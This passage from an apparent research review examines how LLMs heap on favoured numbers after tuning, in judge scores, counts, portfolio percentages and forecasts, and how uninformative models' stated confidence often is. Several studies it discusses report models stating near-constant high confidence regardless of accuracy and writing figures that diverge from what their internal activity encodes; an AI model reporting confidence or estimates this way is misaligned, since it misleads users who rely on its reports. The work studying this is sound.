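In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning causes heaping in model judges' scores. They used the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B to score items that people had also rated. The items were translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections from one English and two Japanese datasets. For each item, they drew ten scores on a scale from 0 to 9 at a temperature of 0.7, moved any score outside that range to the nearest endpoint, and averaged the ten.

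After tuning, scores clustered near 8. The distributions looked similar for most language pairs, even though the human ratings varied considerably between pairs. Nepali and Sinhala were exceptions, as their scores did not concentrate excessively on particular values.

Sato and colleagues measured the concentration by kurtosis:

kurtosis = the mean of ((score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation)⁴, minus 3

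A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0, while a distribution with a sharp peak and a few distant scores has a high kurtosis. The measure of agreement with people was the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings.

| Model and task | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English–German | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
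| Mistral, English–German | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, Nepali–English | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3, Romanian–English | 0.56 | −1.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2, Romanian–English | 0.10 | −0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, English grammar | 2.23 | 3.51 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Gemma's English–German scores are the most extreme case. Across all the translation results, kurtosis rose with tuning in 15 of 28 cases and fell in 13. It rose for Gemma in all seven language pairs but fell for Qwen2 in six and for Llama 3 in five. It rose more consistently on two other tasks, in all 12 cases for grammar and in 30 of 36 for rating how difficult words are.

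Tuning usually improved the judging as well. Agreement with people rose in 24 of the 28 translation cases, with all four exceptions involving Gemma, and in 8 of the 12 grammar cases. Scores picked at random don't cluster on any one number, but they are useless as judgements. Sato and colleagues point out that the base models may seem unbiased only because they follow instructions poorly and answer almost at random.

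Kurtosis and agreement correlated at −0.60 on both translation and grammar, so judges with sharper peaks tended to agree less with people. Heaping could cause this by hiding differences in quality. But English–German, where the tuned models had their highest kurtosis, also has the highest kurtosis in the human ratings. If most translations in a set are about equally good, a judge's scores will bunch together and correlate less with the ratings, even if the judge has no favoured number. Still, the pattern holds within English–German, where every model is compared with the same human ratings. Gemma had the highest kurtosis and the lowest agreement, followed by Mistral, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 had lower kurtosis and higher agreement.

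### Why kurtosis is an imperfect measure

Kurtosis measures the shape of a distribution around its mean, and heaping is about how few values the reports fall on. The two can disagree badly, as in these four invented sets of 100 scores:

| Scores | Share of the most common score | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 99 eights and one zero | 99% | 95.0 |
| 90 eights and ten zeros | 90% | 5.1 |
| 50 eights and 50 twos | 50% | −2.0 |
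| Ten of each score from 0 to 9 | 10% | −1.2 |

The first two judges heap almost equally, but their kurtosis differs by a factor of nearly 20 because kurtosis depends heavily on rare, distant scores. The third judge uses only two scores and has the lowest possible kurtosis, below that of a judge who uses the whole scale evenly. If a judge gives every item an 8, the standard deviation is zero and kurtosis is undefined.

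Averaging ten scores per item also makes the kurtosis harder to interpret. Averages of independent random draws approach a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 0. If a base model chose uniformly at random from 0 to 9, its ten-score averages would have a kurtosis of about −0.12. Many of the base models' values are near zero, so they may come from averaging random answers. The averages also hide which numbers the model wrote.

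These flaws weaken the evidence in both directions. Gemma's rise to 128.17 exaggerates the change, although the plotted scores also show a tall peak near 8. Llama 3's fall to −1.45 on Romanian–English might mean that it used more of the scale after tuning or that its scores split into two clusters. Calculating the entropy of the individual answers, or the share that fall on the few most common scores, would settle the question.

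### How tuning could narrow the choice

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows, using people's choices between pairs of answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that when people disagree, this second stage greatly overrepresents the majority. In the standard mathematical account, the tuned model's odds between two answers are

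tuned odds = starting odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to pick 17 and 15, and 55% of people prefer an answer of 17. If β is 1, the tuned model picks 17 in 55% of cases. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and it picks 17 in 88%. A slight preference becomes a strong one.

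People's choices may contain such slight preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research reporting that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when choosing between equally correct ones. Nobody has shown that this happens with numbers, and few annotators are likely to have compared 17 with 15.

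Preference training can't be the only cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared models' answers to open-ended questions after each stage of tuning and found them strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning alone. The stage with the largest loss of variety differs between model families, and the fine-tuning paper also notes that some models are too varied on some tasks. The prompt format may also contribute. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that chat templates, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, themselves reduce variety. This complicates any comparison in which only the tuned model receives a chat prompt.

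Tuning can also push numbers in a particular direction. Preference training often uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the higher score. This is experimental evidence for a cause of overconfidence, but it doesn't explain heaping, because rewarding higher numbers wouldn't favour 95 over 96.

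A general loss of variety also does not explain which number a model will favour in a given task. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), most judges gave the majority of answers a 3 on a scale that went up to 4, although they showed little bias towards 3 when generating random numbers.

### Which causes have experimental support?

Huang and Liu ran the strongest experiment on a single preference. They set one feed-forward neuron in Qwen3 4B to zero and asked for a number from 1 to 40, in wordings they had not used to select the neuron. The share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. They also tested 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size, and none raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. The effect appeared in two related Qwen models, but in Qwen3 14B and one of OpenAI's open models no single neuron met their criterion.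 Together with the pruning results, this shows that particular neurons can control how often a model writes a number, but not how training gave them that role.

Among the causes in training, tuning has the best support, which comes from an experiment in which Jang and colleagues added the changes made by tuning to a base model in steps. The type of tuning also matters. *LoVeC* (2025), a study of training models to state their confidence, gives an example in which supervised fine-tuning left the probabilities of neighbouring confidence scores in almost no order, while reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence produced an orderly peak around the chosen score. These experiments don't show which part of ordinary tuning makes models concentrate on a few numbers. Sato and colleagues could not investigate this because developers do not fully disclose their tuning data and methods.

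The failure to match stated odds is better seen as a symptom than a separate cause. Lovering and colleagues showed experimentally that swapping the order of two options changes the answer. This explains why a model prefers one listed option over another, but not why it prefers 42 when the prompt lists no options.

The evidence that models favour certain numbers because they appear often in training text remains correlational. This explanation is plausible for round percentages and small digits, but weak for random choices, where models avoid some of the most common numbers. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers appear, then compare which numbers each model favours before and after the same tuning.

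## How do favoured numbers distort counts, estimates and forecasts?

A preference for numbers such as 17 or 42 is harmless when any number will do, but it can cause errors in counting, where only one answer is right. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the cipher task described earlier, also asked the tuned version of Llama 3 8B to count the letters in rows of one repeated letter, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 100. The model was often right when the true count was a common number such as a multiple of 10. At most other lengths its accuracy was 0%, and most numbers in the range never appeared among its answers.

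Its overall accuracy was 11.5%. A perfect counter that rounded every total to the nearest ten would score about the same, because it would be right on only ten of the 100 lengths, but its average error would be 2.5 letters. Accuracy can't distinguish that kind of rounding from much worse counting, because 20 and 90 are both marked wrong for a row of 23.

### Is the right count inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model often has the information it needs but that its prior leads it to a different answer. They tried two remedies on counting and two other tasks in which Llama 3 prefers common answers. One was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other was light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights on a few thousand examples and leaves the original weights unchanged.

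| Method | Counting | Forming acronyms | Decoding a cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 12.8% | 31.9% |
| Added sentence in the prompt | 49.2% | 46.3% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The fine-tuning and test examples had no correct counts in common. A model that correctly counted 43 letters in the test could not have memorised what a row of 43 looks like during fine-tuning, so Zhang and colleagues infer that it could already represent that length. The peaks at multiples of 10 also disappeared, and accuracy now fell as the rows grew longer, as we would expect if the remaining errors came from the difficulty of counting. Fine-tuning helped much less with multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times, two tasks in which no answer is common enough to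 be a favourite.

This is good evidence but not proof, because fine-tuning could have taught the model a way of counting that also works on new lengths, and the safeguard doesn't rule that out. The added sentence is better evidence in this respect because it involves no training and contains no information about the count, though it may change how the model does the task. Zhang and colleagues also tried to read the count directly with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The probe did well on counts it had seen in training, but its accuracy was 0% on new ones.

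### Percentages with no single right answer

Financial advice has no exact answer, so a preference for round numbers is harder to call an error. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among up to 20 investment products. The percentages had to add up to 100, and the prompt contained no request for round numbers. Depending on the model, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5.

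Ross and Lo use an index that is 0 at a share of 20%, roughly what a model with no preference would produce, and 1 when every percentage is a multiple of 5:

bias index = (share of multiples of 5 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80

For a share of 97%, the index is (0.97 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.96. Ross and Lo also ran each model with instructions to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before advising:

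| Model | Multiples of 5, no search | Index | Multiples of 5, with search | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.00 | 96% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 family (three models) | 89–97% | 0.87–0.96 | 63–69% | 0.54–0.61 |

The index slightly overstates the preference because the percentages in a portfolio must sum to 100. If five of six percentages are multiples of 5, the sixth must be one too. But this can't explain index values near 1.

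Ross and Lo don't establish why searching reduced the heaping, which they call "round-number anchoring". The results don't fit well with the explanation that models spread the money over more products after searching, leaving small holdings such as 3% that are harder to round to a multiple of 5. GPT-4o's portfolios became more diversified than any other model's after searching, yet its percentages stayed round, while GPT-5.4's diversification barely changed and its rounding fell sharply. Search results full of precise figures may instead lead the model to write precise figures of its own.

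The rounding probably does a client little harm, since few advisers could defend 22% in bonds over 20%. A more serious fault was that the advice depended heavily on the client's stated tolerance for risk. When Ross and Lo trained simpler models to predict the allocations from the client profiles, risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's allocation to shares and 55% for GPT-5.4's. With search, the three GPT-5.4 models gave less rounded percentages, but their portfolios became more alike from one client to the next.

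### Likelihoods and forecasts

Models' estimates of likelihood are distorted in a different way, with a gap in the middle of the scale. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) split each of 105 items from an existing test of commonsense reasoning into two, making 210 everyday inferences. One was that someone with a flat bike tyre pumped air into it. For each inference, 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) each gave 30 ratings.

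People's ratings clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave a rating near the middle, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. The models' median ratings were close to people's for very likely and very unlikely inferences but not for those in between. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this gap, because when a new group of people rated 30 of the items, their averages correlated at 0.98 with the original ones.

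More reasoning did not fill the gap, as raising the models' reasoning effort never produced a statistically significant change in a median rating on those 30 items. The models don't seem to have overlooked other outcomes either, since they explicitly considered some in 90 of the 100 reasoning texts that Kamath and colleagues inspected. These results still aren't evidence of miscalibration, because the human ratings are opinions, not observed frequencies.

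Forecasts of real events allow a test of calibration. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with relevant news summaries. Most models were overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. About half of the events that Qwen3 32B forecast as near-certain happened. These models are now old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus results and other research, puts newer systems ahead of the public but still behind the best forecasters.

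Neither Lu nor Kamath and colleagues counted how often models gave round values, so their results don't show whether forecasts heap at round values as strongly as investment percentages do. Some researchers seem to expect that they do. *AlphaBet* (2026) prompts models that forecast from evidence an agent has gathered to give granular probabilities, and *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested an instruction not to favour round numbers unnecessarily.

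We can calculate how much rounding would cost. Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, so the penalty for reporting q instead of p is (q − p)². Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points moves a forecast by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.0025 to the penalty. In Lu's test, the best model, o3, scored 0.135 and GPT-4o scored 0.188, a gap about 20 times that maximum. Lu cites research in which typical human forecasters favoured multiples of 10% and the best ones used single percentage points, but notes that finer forecasts aren't automatically more accurate.

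Favoured numbers do more damage when they are far from what the model's evidence supports or when the event is rare. Reporting 95% for an event with a probability of 75% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, which is 16 times the most that rounding to the nearest ten percentage points can add. Reporting 5% instead of 1% adds only 0.0016, but over 1,000 such events the forecasts would imply 50 occurrences when the right expectation is 10, an error that would matter greatly to an insurer.

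### Asking for several estimates

If a model's single answer is likely to be a favoured number, averaging several estimates might bring the result closer to the evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this by having models give five estimates with weights in one reply, then taking the weighted average. In one example, a model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the average was 1.925%. The average is less round than the direct answer, but it isn't necessarily better.

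Jhang compared the two formats across five kinds of judgement bias, using six model configurations that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The study specified 45 statistical tests in advance, some of which checked only whether a bias existed. Eleven detected an effect, but only one of these effects was clearly large enough to meet the study's threshold for practical importance, and it was an increase in error. When the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, the five-estimate format increased the error of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by about 10 percentage points. The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

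The five-estimate format also had mixed effects on anchoring. It reduced Qwen3 8B's average score on an anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. A score of 0 means that irrelevant numbers in the prompt have no effect on answers, and 1 means that answers move as far as those numbers do.

A later experiment tested four other configurations on problems with exact answers. The updating problems required the model to combine a base rate with new evidence. The framing problems required it to combine two groups' rates, which the prompt gave as either success rates or failure rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points, and the last row shows how far the answer moved when only the framing changed.

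| Measure | One estimate | Step-by-step calculation | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, updating problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error, framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between framings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Giving several estimates improved results on the framing problems but worsened them on the updating problems. The weighted format's benefit on framing problems came largely from one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Calculating step by step worked better than both multi-estimate formats on every measure.

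Asking for the weights raised the errors by 2 to 4 points, but ignoring the weights when averaging the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1. The request must therefore have changed the estimates themselves.

A related result from Jhang, who did not measure heaping, shows that less clustering doesn't guarantee better estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, 31% of the answers to one set of updating problems included a number from the question. On scales ending at 13 or 15, the share fell below 2%, but the average error rose by almost 7 percentage points. Jhang cautions that the lower share doesn't necessarily mean less copying, since a shorter scale also changes which numbers a model can write.

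### Judgement or expression?

A model that writes 20% may or may not have a more precise estimate that it does not express. The counting results and a study of number comparisons both favour the view that it does have one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). They also trained linear probes to predict the answer from the models' internal activity.

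| Model | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

Mistral did no better than the 50% expected from guessing because it nearly always answered with the second number. The much larger GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly, so the problem is less severe in stronger models. Yuchi and colleagues could not probe GPT-4.1's internal activity.

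The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on the task, while the models saw only one worked example. After Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the seven open models they had probed, the average accuracy of the written answers rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the accuracy of the written answers to 95%. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect the models' unfamiliarity with the task. Yuchi and colleagues also point out that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

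Other evidence suggests that some of the distortion arises in the judgement itself, where better wording of the final answer can't fix it. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models confuse a number's size with its spelling. For example, 699 and 700 are close in value but differ in all three digits, while 700 and 100 differ in only one. Telling the model to treat the numbers as integers reduced the confusion but didn't eliminate it, and the confusion led to wrong answers in a realistic decision task.

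It remains unclear whether models hold internal estimates and forecasts that differ from the numbers they write. A model could correctly represent the number of letters in a row of 43 and then misreport it, but it may have no internal value for a client's ideal share of bonds until it writes one. Jhang's result on weights also shows that the form of the request can alter the estimates, so a more precise answer in a new format doesn't prove that the model already had that answer.

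### What a round figure tells a reader

Suppose an AI-written report states that 20% of a company's complaints were about delivery. The model may have calculated the figure from records or simply estimated it. If half the percentages in such reports are estimates, and 20% of the calculated ones happen to be multiples of 5, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular figure is an estimate:

| Share of estimates that are multiples of 5 | If the figure is a multiple of 5 | If it is not |
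|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 6% |
| 65% | 76% | 30% |

The two rows roughly match what Ross and Lo found for the GPT-5.4 models without and with web search, although the rates may differ in other tasks. A round figure should make a reader more suspicious that the model was estimating. An unround figure such as 23% is reassuring only if the model nearly always rounds its estimates, and models that search the web may not. The number of cases also matters, because any share of 20 complaints is a multiple of 5%.

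Because a favoured number can be far from what the evidence supports, a reader can't safely assume that an estimate of 20% means "between 17.5% and 22.5%". Comparing round figures is riskier. Even if the model rounded perfectly to the nearest 5%, a rise from 22% to 23% would appear as a rise from 20% to 25%, and a rise from 18% to 22% would not appear at all. A reader who needs to rely on such a change should ask for the counts, such as 23 of 114 complaints. A program can produce them by counting labelled cases instead of asking the model for a rate.

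## How informative is the confidence a model states?

We can't check a model's 95% confidence in an answer from that answer alone, so we collect many answers and compare the stated confidences with how often the answers were right. This shows whether the confidences match the model's accuracy (calibration) and whether right answers tend to get higher confidences than wrong ones (discrimination). The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and a model that gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

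A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions. The stated confidences were typically multiples of 5 and mostly lay between 80% and 100%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through a set of school maths problems, it stated 100% confidence every time and got 93.6% of them right. Its confidence was only 6.4 points too high on average, but because it never varied, it couldn't show which answers were wrong. When the models were simply asked for an answer and a confidence, GPT-4's AUROC averaged 0.627 over the eight sets, where 0.5 is chance, and the other models' averages were between 0.51 and 0.56.

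### Heaping on the 0–100 scale

Dai and Wang found the same heaping in six newer models. They asked for a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most common confidence | Its share of answers | Share of top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy at the most common confidence |
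|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 68% | 71% |

Gemini's confidences had an entropy of 0.95 bits, slightly less than a fair coin toss. Stated confidences also cluster on a few values in text classification. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found at most 12 different values on any dataset.

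### Are the models simply right that often?

A model can reasonably state a confidence of 95 often if it is right on 95% of those answers. The last column of the table shows that every model's accuracy at its favourite value is 10 to 29 points below that value. This accuracy is also barely higher than the model's accuracy on all answers, so a user learns very little from seeing the favourite number.

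The favourite confidence also stayed the same when the questions changed. GPT-5.2 favoured 95 on all three sets, but when it stated 95, its answers were correct 89% of the time on general knowledge, 85% on maths and 81% on misconceptions.

However, either the accuracies or the AUROC that Dai and Wang report for Gemini must be wrong. They report an AUROC of 0.79 and conclude that heaped confidences still roughly rank answers. But their accuracy figures imply that Gemini stated a confidence of 100 for 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. If we pair a right answer with a wrong one, both have a confidence of 100 about 45% of the time, and only the wrong one does about 20% of the time. This limits the AUROC to roughly 0.6, even if the confidences below 100 separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

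Other evidence also supports the reply to the objection. On the school maths problems, Xiong and colleagues found that models' accuracy was far below their stated confidence when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, provide a check that doesn't use accuracy at all. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Separately, they let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If p is the probability of being right, then

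expected score from answering = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answering is worthwhile whenever p is above two thirds, and at 90% it earns 0.7 points on average. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more. Those passes are hard to reconcile with the stated confidence, though the error may not be in the stated number, because small models may apply the scoring rule badly.

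### Information that shows up only in averages

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which seven instruction-tuned models answered 524 trivia questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. On average, 91.7% of the confidences were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a confidence below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance.

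The confidences still carried some information. When Cacioli averaged each question's confidences across the seven models, the averages correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model nearly always writes 95 but occasionally writes 60, and does so more often on hard questions:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing 95 | 95% | 80% |
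| Chance of writing 60 | 5% | 20% |
| Average confidence | 93.25 | 88 |

The averages of many reports clearly separate easy questions from hard ones, but a single report rarely does. If half of all questions are hard, seeing a 95 lowers the chance that a question is hard only from 50% to 46%. Seeing a 60 raises it to 80%, but the model writes 60 only one time in eight. The AUROC for telling easy questions from hard ones is 0.575 with a single report, which is all a user with one answer from one model has, and 0.79 with the average of seven independent reports.

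Cacioli concludes that the models have information about difficulty that is lost when they state a confidence. This is slightly too strong, because the averages are calculated from stated confidences and so must reflect some of that information. But it affects the stated confidence too rarely to help with a single answer, and an operator can't sort answers by confidence when up to 97% of them have the same value. The study used small models, greedy decoding and one short prompt, so it doesn't rule out that these models could do better with a different prompt.

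Other experiments suggest that models have more information than their stated confidence conveys. On the school maths problems, Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.548 from GPT-3.5's stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning. When they sampled five answers and used the agreement among them as the confidence, the AUROC was 0.927.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four larger models, including GPT-4o. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These choices separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But they improved predictions of which questions a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities, so stated confidence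 contains some information that the token probabilities don't. The models' internal activity contained more information than either measure.

### Hard and easy questions

A confidence that barely moves is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Suppose a model's confidence is exactly right when its accuracy is 80%, but changes by only 2 points for every 10-point change in accuracy:

| Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
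|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 72% | +32 points |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Easy | 95% | 83% | −12 points |

In general,

overconfidence = (1 − s) × (c − accuracy)

where c is the level at which confidence and accuracy agree (80% here) and s is how far confidence moves for each point of accuracy (0.2 here). If s is 1, the model is calibrated at every level of difficulty. If s is 0, it always states c. For any value in between, a tester can make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

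*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one that varies only the difficulty. They gave the models a person's sex and current age, and asked for a predicted age at death and the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. When the margin widened from 1 year to 20, the correct probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the average stated probability rose only 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%. This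 gives an s of about 0.56.

The models differed greatly. The last column below shows how strongly overconfidence rose with difficulty. It corresponds roughly to 1 − s, so a model whose confidence doesn't change with difficulty scores 1.

| Model | Multiples of 5 | Average stated confidence | Average correct probability | Hard–easy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 100% | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
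| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5% | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Rounding alone can't explain this, because Claude Sonnet 4 rounded nearly as often and had a much smaller hard–easy effect. Rounding to multiples of 5 still leaves 21 values, which is enough to separate easy questions from hard ones if the model moves between them. Confidence becomes uninformative when the model stays at one or two values whatever the question.

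Stated confidence correlated with the correct probability at 0.94 on average for the five models marketed as reasoning models, and at 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also used multiples of 5 less often, in 61.1% of reports compared with 91.4%. The groups differ in size and training too, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Models can be extremely overconfident on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidences 60 to 78 points above accuracy. In the worst cases, accuracy was low and the models stated high confidence even though their token probabilities were spread over several answers.

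### Models that use more of the scale

Some recent models state much more informative confidences. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 four-option questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidences over the whole scale, and its accuracy rose steadily with them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and its accuracy hardly differed between the two ranges.

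The Brier score, the average squared error introduced above for forecasts, shows how informative these confidences are. A model that always stated its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence would score a(1 − a). If a model scores lower than that, its confidences must contain information about individual answers. The table compares the actual score with a(1 − a) for some of the models that gave a usable answer every time.

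| Model | Accuracy | Brier score if confidence were constant | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 |

Flash-Lite would have scored far better by stating a confidence of 55 every time. Claude Opus 4.6's score was more than two fifths lower than a constant confidence would have given it.

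Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well here, although it gave 100 on most of Dai and Wang's questions. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. A quarter of the questions here were unknowable, so a model could improve its score by recognising them and stating a low confidence. The prompt gave the number to use, defining 25 as a random guess among four options. The cluster near 25 therefore isn't good evidence of a favoured number, because the models may have been following the instruction or may have been anchored by the 25 in the prompt.

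The confidence stated by newer and larger models isn't always more informative. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot with 108 scored questions per model, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919. The small GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.873, higher than the newer GPT-5 nano's 0.644. GPT-5.5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 78.6% even though it answered every question correctly. Its AUROC is undefined because it gave no wrong answers.

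A wider spread of stated confidences is also not an improvement in itself. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with a confidence calculated from the model's logits. Where the stated confidences were more spread out, the two measures ranked answers more similarly but differed more in value.

### How much depends on the way of asking?

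Different ways of asking for confidence should give similar results if stated confidence measures something stable. Besides the number and the option to pass, Ghosh and colleagues offered a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The labels correlated with the numbers at only 0.126 and with the decisions to answer at 0.247, while the numbers correlated with the decisions at −0.069. Heaping partly explains the numbers' weak correlations, because values that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with other measures.

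By contrast, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was robust when only the wording changed. Stated confidence scored 0.986 for robustness to rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for a confidence. These scores don't show that stated confidence is informative, because a model that writes 95 for every question would also be robust to rewording.

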